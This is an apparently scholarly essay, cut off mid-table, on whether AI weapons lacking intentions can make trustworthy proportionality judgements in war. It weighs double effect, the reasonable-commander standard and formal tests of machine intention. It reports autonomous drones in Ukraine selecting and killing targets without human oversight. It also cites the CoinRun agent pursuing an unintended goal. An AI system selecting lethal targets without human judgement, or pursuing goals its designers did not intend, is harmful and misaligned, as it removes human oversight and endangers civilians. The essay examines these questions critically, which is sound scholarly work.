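# Can an AI system without intentions be shown to make trustworthy proportionality judgements?

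## What proportionality requires and how the argument runs

In the law and ethics of war, proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Commanders and soldiers have to apply it under pressure and with poor information. Weapons that pick their own targets raise the question of whether a machine could apply the rule instead. One argument against letting it do so is that nobody can show that an AI system judges as the rule demands, because the system has no intentions, is indifferent to the people it may harm, and has internal workings that nobody can follow.

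In an invented case, a rocket launcher has pulled up beside a house, and its crew is about to fire on a town a few kilometres away. The house probably holds four civilians. An armed drone is overhead, out of radio contact with its operators, and its software has about a minute to decide whether to strike. The launcher is plainly a lawful target, but the difficulty is that a strike could harm the civilians in the house.

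### The rule

*Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), a chapter in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of the rules of armed conflict that bind states by custom, gives the standard wording. An attacker may not launch an attack that can be expected to kill or injure civilians, or to damage civilian objects, if that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has the same wording, and Article 57 repeats it among the precautions that attackers must take. Because the rule is also customary, it binds states that never joined the treaty, and it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

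The rule had critics from the start. France voted against Article 51 at the conference that adopted the Protocol, on the ground that paragraph 5 was so complex that it would seriously hamper defence against an invader, though France entered no reservation to it on ratifying. Several other states saw in the principle a danger to civilians, but they had no alternative to offer. (Proportionality in going to war is a different requirement, which weighs the harm of a whole war against its aims.)

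Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack. If the evidence at the time pointed to four people inside the house, and destroying the launcher was not worth the risk to them, the drone strike was disproportionate even if the house turns out to have been empty. If every sign showed an abandoned house but a family was hiding in the cellar, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack a breach. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a fact sheet on cyber operations, uses the standard of a "reasonable commander" to determine what was foreseeable. This is someone with military training and experience who uses in good faith the information reasonably available at the time.

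The duty continues after launch. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm may be excessive. If two children run out of the house while the drone is diving, proportionality has to be judged again. A crew that has fired an unguided shell can't stop it, but a drone may still be able to turn away, in which case its software would have to keep reassessing the attack until the last second or so.

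### The three parts of the judgement

The philosopher Zając (2023), who thinks autonomous weapons could comply with proportionality in many settings, follows the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso in dividing the judgement into three parts. A person or machine has to estimate the civilian harm, assess the military advantage, and then decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

A civilian harm estimate predicts what a particular weapon would do to civilians if it hit a particular target at a given place and time. In the launcher example, using invented numbers, surveillance gives a probability of 0.8 that the four are at home. If they are, the blast has a probability of 0.5 of bringing the house down and killing all of them. For simplicity, the strike otherwise harms no one. The chance of four deaths is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the expected number of deaths is 0.4 × 4 =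 1.6. Because the strike would actually kill either four people or none, a commander may reasonably want to see that spread as well as the average.

Militaries already use software for such estimates, and Zając describes what it does as "physics, not ethics". Zając says that even authors sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that machines can get the basic estimate right. But the description fits the 0.5 better than the 0.8, because a model of blast effects can't estimate whether a family has stayed at home on a given afternoon.

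The estimate also has to include harm beyond the blast. If the strike cut the power line to a clinic and patients died there during the outage, Zając would count those deaths, and the ICRC likewise includes indirect harm that the attacker could foresee. Zając proposes loading machines beforehand with the locations of essential infrastructure, which seldom change. That would help with the clinic but not with the family, because people move around.

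The second part, anticipated military advantage, is harder to quantify. The advantage must be concrete and direct, so an attacker may not count speculative gains or gains that would appear only in the long run. The ICRC also excludes purely political, economic or psychological benefits. Zając cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which limits the advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. Destroying the launcher clearly weakens enemy forces, but how much that matters depends on the surrounding battle. Zając gives the example of a single tank, which may matter little until it blocks the road that a major offensive is about to use. Similarly, destroying a launcher with one salvo left and no resupply is militarily less valuable than destroying one that covers the only bridge out of the town.

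Some lawyers conclude that advantage is relative to the attacking commander's plan, and so in a sense subjective. Zając accepts the point about plans but still holds the assessment to the standard of a reasonable commander, since someone who wildly overrates a useless position should not be allowed to kill more civilians because of that mistake. Saving the townspeople is the most obvious reason to strike, yet the narrow list covers only ground and enemy forces, so it would count their lives only indirectly, through the loss of the launcher. It is hard to believe that the ethical judgement could leave them out.

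The drone would still have to judge excessiveness, by weighing a 0.4 chance of killing four people against the benefit of destroying a launcher and preventing whatever it was about to do. Zając quotes the military lawyer Gary Solis, who says "there is no matrix, no order, no formula" for resolving this dilemma. Zając also grants that reasonable people may disagree about cases near the line. On his reading, the law permits the attack in cases of doubt, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime only where the harm would be "clearly excessive". The legal philosopher Adil Haque would reverse the presumption for ethics, so that combatants should hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. If the launcher case is doubtful, firing would be lawful on Zając's reading but morally wrong if Haque is right.

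The same agent need not do all of these parts. Commanders often rely on estimates from analysts or software, and Zając points out that lawyers and ethicists regularly judge hypothetical attacks, although few of them could calculate a blast radius. So a machine that predicts harm very well may still do the other parts badly. The argument against machine judgement applies most strongly to the weighing.

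### Machines that advise and machines that attack

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", and Zając adopts this definition. Decision-support systems, by contrast, advise a commander. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), a collection of papers from a meeting in The Hague on military AI, lists intelligence, surveillance, risk assessment, detention and target identification among their uses. In one version of the launcher case, such a system sends a headquarters the figure of 1.6 expected deaths, perhaps with a recommendation, and an officer decides. The officer may rely too heavily on the recommendation but is still there to make the judgement, whereas in the drone version no officer is there to make it after launch.

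A weapon is autonomous under this definition if it selects its own targets, even if it does so without weighing anything. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored image of a launcher is therefore autonomous, but it makes no proportionality judgement. Unless a person made that judgement before activating the weapon, nobody made it.

Weapons of roughly this kind have now reportedly killed people in Ukraine. In the better documented case, a Russian drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), published by Semafor, relay an investigation by The New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives more of the investigation's evidence. Wreckage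 of the drones held cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones was transmitting. Investigators believe that operators programmed a drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a gas station, and that it then picked the final target, such as propane tanks, by itself. Meduza adds that armies had previously used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen.

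Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an older and less certain case, a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, that took place around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, but the journal treats the report as unconfirmed, and *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, attributes the claim to a Ukrainian arms maker. The Zaporizhzhia findings rest on a wider range of sources, though these too are largely officials and experts on one side of the war.

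If the reports are right, machines have already taken over from people the choice of final targets in combat, which makes the invented example of the drone above the launcher plausible. But neither case shows a machine judging proportionality badly. In Meduza's account, the Russian drone recognised types of object, and no step in the process included an estimate of who was standing nearby. And if the gas station was not a military objective, the attack broke the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects, and the question of proportionality did not arise.

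### The argument

According to Zając, critics including Amoroso and Peter Asaro think proportionality is among the hardest principles for an autonomous weapon to satisfy. Their reasons differ. The seven-premise argument below is a reconstruction, and no single text contains all of it.

1. Proportionality demands judgement of a certain kind, in which civilian harm counts as a reason against attacking. Acceptable results are not enough.
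2. In people, intention supplies this kind of judgement.
3. An AI system has no intentions and is indifferent to those it may harm.
4. Somebody would therefore have to show that the system judges properly, either by its inner workings or by its record.
5. Its inner workings are opaque.
6. Its record cannot show enough.
7. Whoever exposes civilians to lethal risk must be able to show that the judgement behind the attack is sound.

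It follows from these premises that nobody can show that an AI system makes trustworthy proportionality judgements, and that nobody may delegate such judgements to one. Here, a judge is trustworthy if others have good grounds for delegating the judgement to it.

The first premise is easiest to see when the outcome is good. Suppose the drone spares the house because its software mistook the launcher for a farm lorry. Four people live, but no real proportionality judgement has taken place, because they played no part in the decision. The law gives the premise some support by assessing an attack on what the attacker could expect. If a lucky outcome cannot excuse a reckless attack, results are not all that matters. The "reasonable commander" standard gives the premise less support than it seems to. Although the commander is a person who acts in good faith, the standard fixes what was foreseeable,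 and a machine might foresee exactly what a reasonable commander would have foreseen without being anything like one.

Intention, in the second premise, is an agent's commitment to an end or plan, which guides what the agent does as circumstances change. It is more than a momentary desire. An officer who intends to stop the launcher and to spare the family if she can will look for a different angle of attack, wait thirty seconds if the family seems to be leaving, and call off the strike when the children run out, without needing an instruction for each. The premise is related to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to intend that harm. But the premise concerns how people come to weigh harm well, and someone could accept it while rejecting the doctrine.

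The third premise is that the machine lacks this source of good judgement, and the fourth is about what follows from that. People trust a trained officer to some extent before seeing her record, partly because they take her to have purposes and concerns much like their own. If an AI system has none, people have no basis for that trust and need evidence instead. Without the first three premises, the argument would be an ordinary demand for testing, like those engineers meet for brakes and autopilots. The fourth premise also assumes that this evidence can come only from the system's inner workings or its record, which seems right as long as the machine is to do the judging. Zając's proposals mostly avoid the problem by having people settle the judgement in advance or by keeping the weapons away from civilians.

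A system is opaque when its users cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) comes close to the fifth premise in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece on both Ukrainian cases, which says that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes whose choices nobody can fully predict or explain in advance. People can still learn something by inspecting such a machine. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts who examined its code said that it showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. But knowing that the drone looks for propane tanks is not enough to explain why it dived when it did, or to establish whether people standing nearby would have made any difference.

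Castellanos-Jankiewicz, however, is mainly concerned with blame after the event, and asks who intended the three deaths when the operators had chosen a category of target and no particular victim. The piece concludes that law built on individual human intent will let those responsible escape. The seven premises concern the quality of the judgement before the strike. They would stand even if a commander had accepted full liability in writing for whatever the drone did, because accepting liability is no evidence that the strike was proportionate.

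The sixth premise relies on the fact that proportionality depends on what was foreseeable, while a tally of strikes and civilian deaths records only what happened. If the drone has destroyed fifty launchers and killed no civilians, it may have judged well every time, or forty-nine of the launchers may have been in open fields and the other beside a house that happened to be empty. A better record would compare the drone's decisions with the right decisions on the same evidence, but someone would have to determine what those were, and reasonable people may disagree about the launcher case.

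Only the last premise concerns what anyone ought to do. It places the burden of proof on whoever deploys the weapon. Without it, the other six premises would leave a question about the machine unanswered but would not amount to an objection to using it.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The premises as they stand imply only that nobody can show that an AI system judges properly, not that it fails to judge properly or that it never could.

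The first claim is about evidence. It could be true even if the drone judges superbly, just as a new drug may work before anyone has run a trial. It would stop being true if engineers could read a system's reasons or test its decisions convincingly, even if nobody had settled whether machines have intentions.

The second premise is only that intention supplies the right kind of judgement in people, so something else might supply it in a machine. Anyone concluding "it does not" would have to argue that nothing else can, and the third premise would have to be true of the system in question, not just of most systems.

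The claim that an AI system could never make proportionality judgements needs the further premise that no artificial system, however people build it, could come to have intentions or whatever else such judgements require. Evidence about present weapons could not establish this premise, because it covers every possible machine.

The first conclusion is enough for the decision about the launcher. If the seventh premise holds, operators who cannot show that the drone's judgement is sound must not leave the house and the four people in it to that judgement, even if the drone would have decided well.

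## Whether proportionality depends on the intention behind an act

Most attempts to connect proportionality with intention rely on the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine comes from Catholic moral theology, which traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* lists four conditions under which the doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect.

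1. The act is permissible in itself.
2. The agent foresees the bad effect but does not intend it.
3. The bad effect is neither the means to the good effect nor its cause.
4. The harm is proportionate to the good that motivates the act.

Suppose an officer, rather than the drone's software, decides whether to attack the launcher beside the house. The launcher is a military target, so attacking it is permissible in itself. She hopes the four people in the house survive, and their deaths would do nothing to stop the rockets. She still has to decide whether a 0.4 chance of killing all four is excessive.

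Gould illustrates the doctrine of double effect with two mission planners who order the same raid. The "strategic bomber" wants to destroy a site that supplies the enemy's war effort and foresees that noncombatants nearby will die. The "terror bomber" chooses the same site in order to kill those noncombatants and frighten the enemy into giving up. Although the same people die in both cases, the doctrine permits the strategic bomber's raid, if it is proportionate, and forbids the terror bomber's.

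Under the doctrine of double effect, intention and proportionality are separate conditions. The terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians, may not attack even if the raid would kill three people and shorten the war by a year. A strategic bomber with blameless intentions who flattens a block of flats to destroy one lorry fails on proportionality alone. Double effect therefore gives a reason to think that a bad intention can rule out an attack before its proportionality is assessed, but no reason to think that assessing proportionality requires an intention.

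A machine that intends nothing also meets the condition that an agent must not intend harm. It does not intend the deaths in the house, any more than a landslide would. But Gould mentions an alternative wording, on which the agent must intend only the good effect, and *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (Trumbull, 2023) uses similar wording. The machine fails that version because it does not intend the good effect either. The objection to machines therefore has to require that somebody intend the good effect, since a machine can satisfy a ban on intending harm.

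The philosopher Elad Uzan treats intention as part of the proportionality judgement. In an abstract for the Asser Institute conference, he writes that killing one innocent person as a side effect of saving ten may be proportionate, while killing one as an intended means of saving ten is not. Uzan thinks the second killing is disproportionate and not merely wrong, because it could become proportionate if it saved a hundred. He suggests that a machine could use decision theory to account for some of this, and gives an example scoring rule in which each intentional killing of a civilian counts −10 and each death foreseen as a side effect counts −5.

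Under that rule, the 1.6 expected deaths at the house score −8 points as a side effect and −16 if the attacker intends them. If destroying the launcher were worth 12 points, the strike would be proportionate in the first case and disproportionate in the second. The score therefore depends on somebody's plan, but the drone's camera shows only a house and a launcher. Programmers could score every civilian death at −5, on the ground that the weapon never aims at civilians, but then the rule would no longer take intention into account. Uzan doubts that AI can yet completely replace human moral judgement in war.

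### Intending to spare civilians

Michael Walzer thought that double effect asked too little of soldiers, since not wanting civilians dead takes no effort or risk. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he demands a double intention: soldiers must aim at the military target and also aim to reduce the civilian harm they foresee, accepting some risk to themselves to do so. One of his examples comes from the memoir of a British soldier in the First World War, whose unit was throwing bombs into cellars where German troops might be hiding. Civilians were sheltering in some of the cellars, so he and another man shouted down the steps before they threw anything, though this gave any Germans below the chance to shoot first. At one cellar a young woman came up just as they were about to pull the pins.

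The theologian Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly requires that attackers not intend to harm noncombatants, and that they make that intention real by "earnestly seeking to avoid causing such harm". How much risk to civilians they may then take depends on how important the objective is, whether they could feasibly achieve it with less risk, and what political consequences the deaths would have. Biggar therefore rejects the military analyst Paul Scharre's suggestion that a weapon could observe proportionality if its programmers limited how many civilians' lives it could risk.

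This ties intention much more closely to proportionality than double effect does. Suppose two officers both sincerely hope that the family survives. One delays the strike to look for a safer way and asks for a smaller warhead. The other fires at once. On Biggar's account, only the careful officer has made her intention real, and the other is not entitled to call the deaths a regrettable side effect. The law treats such measures as precautions, separate from weighing harm against advantage, but they change what is weighed. If a smaller warhead cuts the chance that the house collapses from 0.5 to 0.1, expected deaths fall from 1.6 to 0.32.

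Engineers could build a drone that did everything the careful officer did and even ran more risk than she would, since flying low past the windows endangers a machine rather than a pilot. This may not satisfy Walzer, whose soldiers risk their own lives for strangers. A drone has no life to risk, and if it is destroyed, the loss falls on whoever needs the launcher destroyed. Perhaps the operators have the double intention when they programme the drone to accept such losses, but they would have it towards civilians in general, without knowing about this particular house.

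Biggar does not expect a weapon to show prudence, but he accepts that a grave enough threat could make it proportionate to launch a fully autonomous one, provided that the people launching it have considered the worst that could happen and judged it worth risking. Those people then supply both the intention and the judgement of proportionality.

Mark Swiatek's argument from right intention also concerns the people who deploy the weapon. Right intention, which he traces to Augustine, requires those who fight to have a proper aim. Weapons that recognise people by biometric data rely on probable matches, some of which will be wrong, so anyone who deploys such a weapon knows that it will attack some noncombatants as if they were targets. Swiatek regards this as deliberate targeting of noncombatants, which may violate right intention even if soldiers would have killed more of them by accident.

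The word "deliberate" seems too strong. If the software is right 95 times in 100, the commander can foresee the five mistakes, but they do not serve her plan, and she would prefer software that made none. The doctrine of double effect would class them as side effects. Swiatek has a point that the weapon aims at the person it has misidentified, so the death is not incidental to an attack on something else. But the same is true of a soldier who shoots a civilian she has mistaken for a combatant, and few people would say she intended to kill a civilian. The argument also bears more on distinction than on proportionality.

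### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a more demanding argument. They start from a traditional condition on going to war, that a state with a just cause must also fight because of that cause. They extend it to soldiers in battle, requiring anyone who makes life-and-death decisions to act for the right reasons. They say a machine cannot do this because it does not act for reasons at all, and they conclude that there is something wrong with letting it make such decisions. Robillard (2018) rejects the argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He classes the objection as pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against using the weapon but that other considerations could outweigh it.

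Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support their view with two imagined soldiers. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes the first, Racist Soldier, who fights in a just war and keeps to its rules but kills out of hatred for the enemy. The second is a sociopath, whose case *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes in full. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see harm to someone as a reason against an act. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and proves very effective. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon, which is just as unmoved by moral reasons.

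They also stipulate that he complies with distinction and proportionality. This counts against the premise that a proportionality judgement must treat civilian harm as a reason against attacking. If a man who doesn't treat harm as a reason can still comply with proportionality, then acting for the right reasons is an additional requirement. Someone could reply that the stipulation is unrealistic. Because no formula settles which harms are excessive, a man with no feel for why harm matters would have to copy other people's verdicts, and he would go wrong in situations they had never discussed. This may well be true, but it concerns only how reliable he is.

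Suppose he is remotely piloting a drone above the launcher, and the strike is proportionate. He has tried other angles because his orders require it, and he is about to fire because he likes completing orders. A second pilot beside him has the same evidence and would also fire, though with regret, and she can cut his link to the drone. If his strike is wrong, she seems to have a reason to stop it. But stopping it would leave the town under rocket fire, and it would spare the family a risk that she would have imposed on them herself. It is hard to see what she could object to in the strike itself. She may think badly of him, and she has good reason to keep him off tomorrow's mission, when something may happen that his orders don't cover.

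So the single strike looks permissible, though it reveals a bad character. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that their claim concerns the decision to deploy him, and a commander who can choose should certainly prefer the conscientious pilot, partly because the sociopath is more dangerous. If the two pilots would do the same thing in every possible situation, some people will still prefer the conscientious one and others will not. Those who do may believe that we owe the people in the house a decision by someone who cares about their lives. This is a serious moral view, but reactions to the example are weak evidence for it, because few readers can hear that a man is a sociopath and go on supposing that he is perfectly safe.

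Dombrovszki denies that soldiers need the right intention. He thinks it is plausibly enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, because responsibility in an army runs up the chain of command. He adds that the likeness to the sociopath is intended, because armies want machines without a moral sense that will follow directions precisely. His reply works well when a commander orders a strike on a launcher whose surroundings she knows, but less well when a drone has lost contact and come across a house she never considered.

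He also objects that the requirement would apply to driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose who lives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that cars serve peaceful purposes and will rarely face such choices. If that answer fails, they are willing to hold cars to the same high standard.

Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that, as far as reasons go, machines are preferable to ordinary troops, and only ideal troops would be preferable to machines. Ordinary troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will kill from hatred, which a machine cannot do. Whether Young is right depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose that nine soldiers in ten act for the right reasons and the tenth acts from hatred. Replacing them with machines removes the hatred, but also the nine cases in which someone took the deaths seriously.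 On a simple count, the machines are preferable only if the tenth soldier's hatred is bad enough to outweigh the other nine soldiers' right reasons.

Madock argues that the requirement leads to an absurd conclusion. He imagines that nations agree to settle their wars by having machines fight one another in an empty zone, so that nobody dies. He thinks such a war must be permissible, but the requirement would condemn it because the machines would not act for reasons. However, a requirement about matters of life and death arguably does not apply where no life is at stake. The example is also irrelevant to the house, because in a war without civilians there is nothing for proportionality to protect.

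Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom proposed the original explanation, concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They now appeal instead to the inability of machines to understand the value of human life. Their question is about combatants, though, so the case of the family in the house would need a separate argument.

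### The reasonable commander

International lawyers have applied the rule without asking whether the attacker meant well. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges wrote that an attack's proportionality depends on whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had suggested that military advantage should be weighed against civilian harm as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them.

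Together, the two texts cover both the estimate of harm and its weighing against the advantage. Neither makes the lawfulness of the attack depend on the actual attacker's motives. The *Galić* judges did require proof, before convicting anyone of a disproportionate attack, that the person launched it wilfully and knew of circumstances that gave reason to expect excessive casualties. This state of mind bears on the attacker's guilt, and someone can have such knowledge without wanting any casualties. Purpose matters more directly elsewhere in the law. Additional Protocol I prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and the tribunal also convicted Galić of that.

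The unmoved soldier's strike therefore passes the legal test, and so would a machine's if a reasonable commander could have made the same decision on the same information. The premise that civilian harm must count as a reason against attacking still stands, because a reasonable commander gives that harm proper weight. But the test suggests a weaker reading of the premise, on which a decision need only respond to civilian harm, meaning that it would have gone the other way if the expected harm had been much greater. The law requires this responsiveness but does not specify what must produce it. A pilot who fires when four people are at risk and holds fire when forty are has made decisions that respond to harm, even if he feels nothing about either group.

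Courts can only use standards for which they can obtain evidence, and motives are hard to prove. So we can't infer from the legal test that motives are morally irrelevant. An argument that they are irrelevant has to come from moral philosophy.

### Thomson and Scanlon

In "Self-Defense" (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the factory but not if he would be aiming at the children. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, not his own intentions. Her diagnosis is that people who disagree confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows the agent to be a bad person, and this also fits the case of the unmoved soldier.

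Defenders of double effect often appeal to intuitions about runaway trolleys, which Trumbull reviews. Most people say a bystander may divert a trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Most also say she may not stop it by pushing a man with a large backpack in front of it, although one person dies and five live in either case. According to double effect, the cases differ because she uses the man as a means. Thomson explains the difference without referring to intention. On her account, the bystander at the switch moves an existing danger onto fewer people and does so without infringing anyone's rights. If her explanation is as good, the intuitions do not show that intention matters.

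Her explanation does not justify the officer above the launcher in firing, because the missile is a new danger to the house and the officer is not diverting the rockets there. Trumbull argues that objective facts, not the attacker's intentions, determine whether a killing is justified, and that knowingly killing innocent civilians never is, even when the law allows it. He would still keep the legal rule, because without it states would push to widen the class of people they may attack directly. If he is right and the four people are innocent, the morally correct decision is not to fire, whoever makes it. Without double effect, a machine would not need an intention, but it might face a much stricter standard.

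T. M. Scanlon, whom Gould quotes, challenges double effect on the grounds that no one has given "a satisfying theoretical explanation" of why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter morally. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he distinguishes between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it to criticise how somebody decided. Intention matters mainly for the second use. On his view, the terror bomber's raid is wrong because killing civilians to frighten a government cannot justify dropping bombs, whatever the pilot has in mind.

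Scanlon concedes that intention has predictive significance, because knowing what an agent intends helps others foresee what the agent will do. If the children leave the hospital before the raid, a pilot who wants to destroy the factory will carry on, while one who wants to kill the children will look for them elsewhere. The likely effects of an act do bear on whether it is permissible. This explains quite well why an army should care whether its officers mean to spare civilians, but it does not make any particular strike's permissibility depend on that intention.

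Defenders of double effect reply that the intention of Thomson's pilot is part of what he is deciding, so he does not discover it by looking inward. "May I bomb the town in order to kill the children?" is a question about a plan, and he can answer it as he would any other practical question. In a 1989 article on double effect, Warren Quinn tried to supply the explanation that Scanlon finds missing. He argued that the terror bomber treats the victims as if they were there for his purposes, since his plan works only through what happens to them, whereas the strategic bomber's plan would work just as well if his victims were somewhere else. The philosopher R. A. Duff, whom Gould quotes, puts the defenders' view in terms of agency, so that how a person is related to a death matters as well as the fact that it occurs.

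Sceptics also worry that attackers can describe their intentions however they like, for instance by claiming that they intend only to drop bombs on a certain building. Duff answers that there are logical limits, since nobody can intend to cut off a living person's head without intending that person's death. The limits are less clear in war. Gould accepts that the distinction between intending and foreseeing is morally significant, but still finds the doctrine too permissive.

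The disagreement is clearest in a case where the agents' intentions make no difference to what they will do next. Suppose that the strategic bomber and the terror bomber each have one bomb, release it at the same moment over the same point, and never fly again. Anyone who thinks that only the terror bomber acts wrongly must hold that intention matters in itself. Quinn's explanation makes this view plausible, since only the terror bomber uses the victims. But the drone above the launcher uses no one in the house, and its software has no plan that depends on their deaths. Even if Quinn is right that certain bad intentions make a killing wrong, it does not follow that a proportionate strike is wrong because no intention lies behind it. That conclusion needs something like the requirement to act for the right reasons, and the unmoved soldier's strike gives that requirement little support.

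### Constituent or evidence

The premise that intention gives people the right kind of judgement can therefore mean either that intention is part of the judgement or that it is evidence of how someone will judge.

If intention is part of proportionality itself, no test of behaviour can replace it. The drone's decisions could match those of the best officers on ten thousand houses without the drone making a single proportionality judgement. The argument against the drone would then need fewer than the seven premises, because it would not matter whether anyone could understand how the software works or how long its record was. Most of the support for this reading comes from Walzer and from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. Its weakness is that the unmoved soldier complies with proportionality, by his creators' own description.

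If intention is evidence, as Scanlon's concession and the legal standard suggest, then other evidence might replace it. Believing that the officer means to spare the family gives us grounds to predict what she would do, even in situations nobody thought to test. Any substitute would have to give us similar grounds for predicting what the drone would do.

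## Whether AI systems lack intention, and what their indifference means

The third premise is that an AI system has no intentions and is indifferent to those it may harm. Hardly anyone would dispute this about an artillery shell, but it is less obvious for software that takes in new information, changes course and writes out reasons for what it does. Whether the premise is true depends partly on the software and partly on what counts as an intention, which philosophers disagree about.

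### Four accounts of intention

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), starts from the question "Why?". In her example, a man moving his arm up and down is also working a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because someone has contaminated the supply, poisoning the people who live there. These all describe one action, which may be intentional under only some of the descriptions. If someone asks why he is pumping and he answers "to fill the tank", he is pumping intentionally, but if someone asks why he is poisoning the household and he says he had no idea that he was, he is not poisoning them intentionally. On this account, the evidence of an intention is that the agent can give its reasons and knows what it is doing without observing itself.

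Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), describes an intention as a commitment within a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday has to work out how to reach the airport, and turns down invitations for Friday evening without reconsidering the trip each time. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that a committed agent may overlook a better option that doesn't fit the plan. Evidence of an intention is that the agent settles on means, rules out conflicting options and sticks with the plan over time. The argument against machine judgement uses "intention" in roughly this sense.

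Daniel Dennett's account is much more permissive. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) explains that we predict an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do, but predict a shopper from what she believes and wants, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. He defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", which includes even a thermostat (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). List prefers instead to treat successful prediction as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

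Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a formal definition of intention that engineers can apply. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed whatever he did.

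The full definition compares the expected payoff of the agent's actual choice with that of an alternative, with certain outcomes held fixed at what they would have been under the actual choice. Both payoffs are calculated from the agent's own beliefs. If the alternative does at least as well, the agent chose as it did for the sake of those outcomes. Because people often act for several reasons, the definition allows a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that makes the alternative as good. Otherwise side effects would count as intended. The same restriction applies to the circumstances in which the outcomes are held fixed.

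Suppose the drone's software gives 12 points for destroying the launcher and subtracts 5 for each expected death. With 1.6 expected deaths, firing scores 12 − 8 = 4 and holding fire scores 0, so the drone fires. If another missile were certain to destroy the launcher, holding fire would score 12 and the drone would not fire. The drone therefore intends to destroy the launcher. If the family faced the same danger whatever the drone did, holding fire would score −8 and the drone would still fire, so it does not intend their deaths.

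If the drone also has a smaller warhead that destroys the launcher only nine times in ten but cuts expected deaths from 1.6 to 0.32, using it scores 10.8 − 1.6 = 9.2, so the drone chooses it. If the large warhead were equally safe for the family, it would score 12 − 1.6 = 10.4, and the drone would switch back. By the formal definition, the drone therefore chooses the small warhead with the intention of making the family safer. This simple arithmetic produces the second half of the double intention that Walzer demands of soldiers, except for the acceptance of personal risk.

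Engineers seldom know a machine's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which researchers fix the outcome in the world and see whether the machine acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the machine always maximises its payoff under any such change and switches actions only when it strictly gains. One of their cases is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained player, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had been collecting coins without intending to. Similarly, a weapon that destroyed every launcher in its trials might have been aiming at something that happened to stand beside launchers.

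### Three machines

The accounts give different verdicts on different kinds of machine. A radar munition flies towards the source of a radar signal and explodes there. A limited classifier combines a trained image classifier with a fixed harm limit. It strikes if the image classifier identifies a launcher with at least 95 per cent confidence and a separate program predicts fewer than two deaths. A language-model agent receives camera reports as text, writes out its reasons and a plan, and then issues commands to a drone.

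| | Anscombe | Bratman | Dennett | Formal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar munition | No | No | Yes, as with a thermostat | No |
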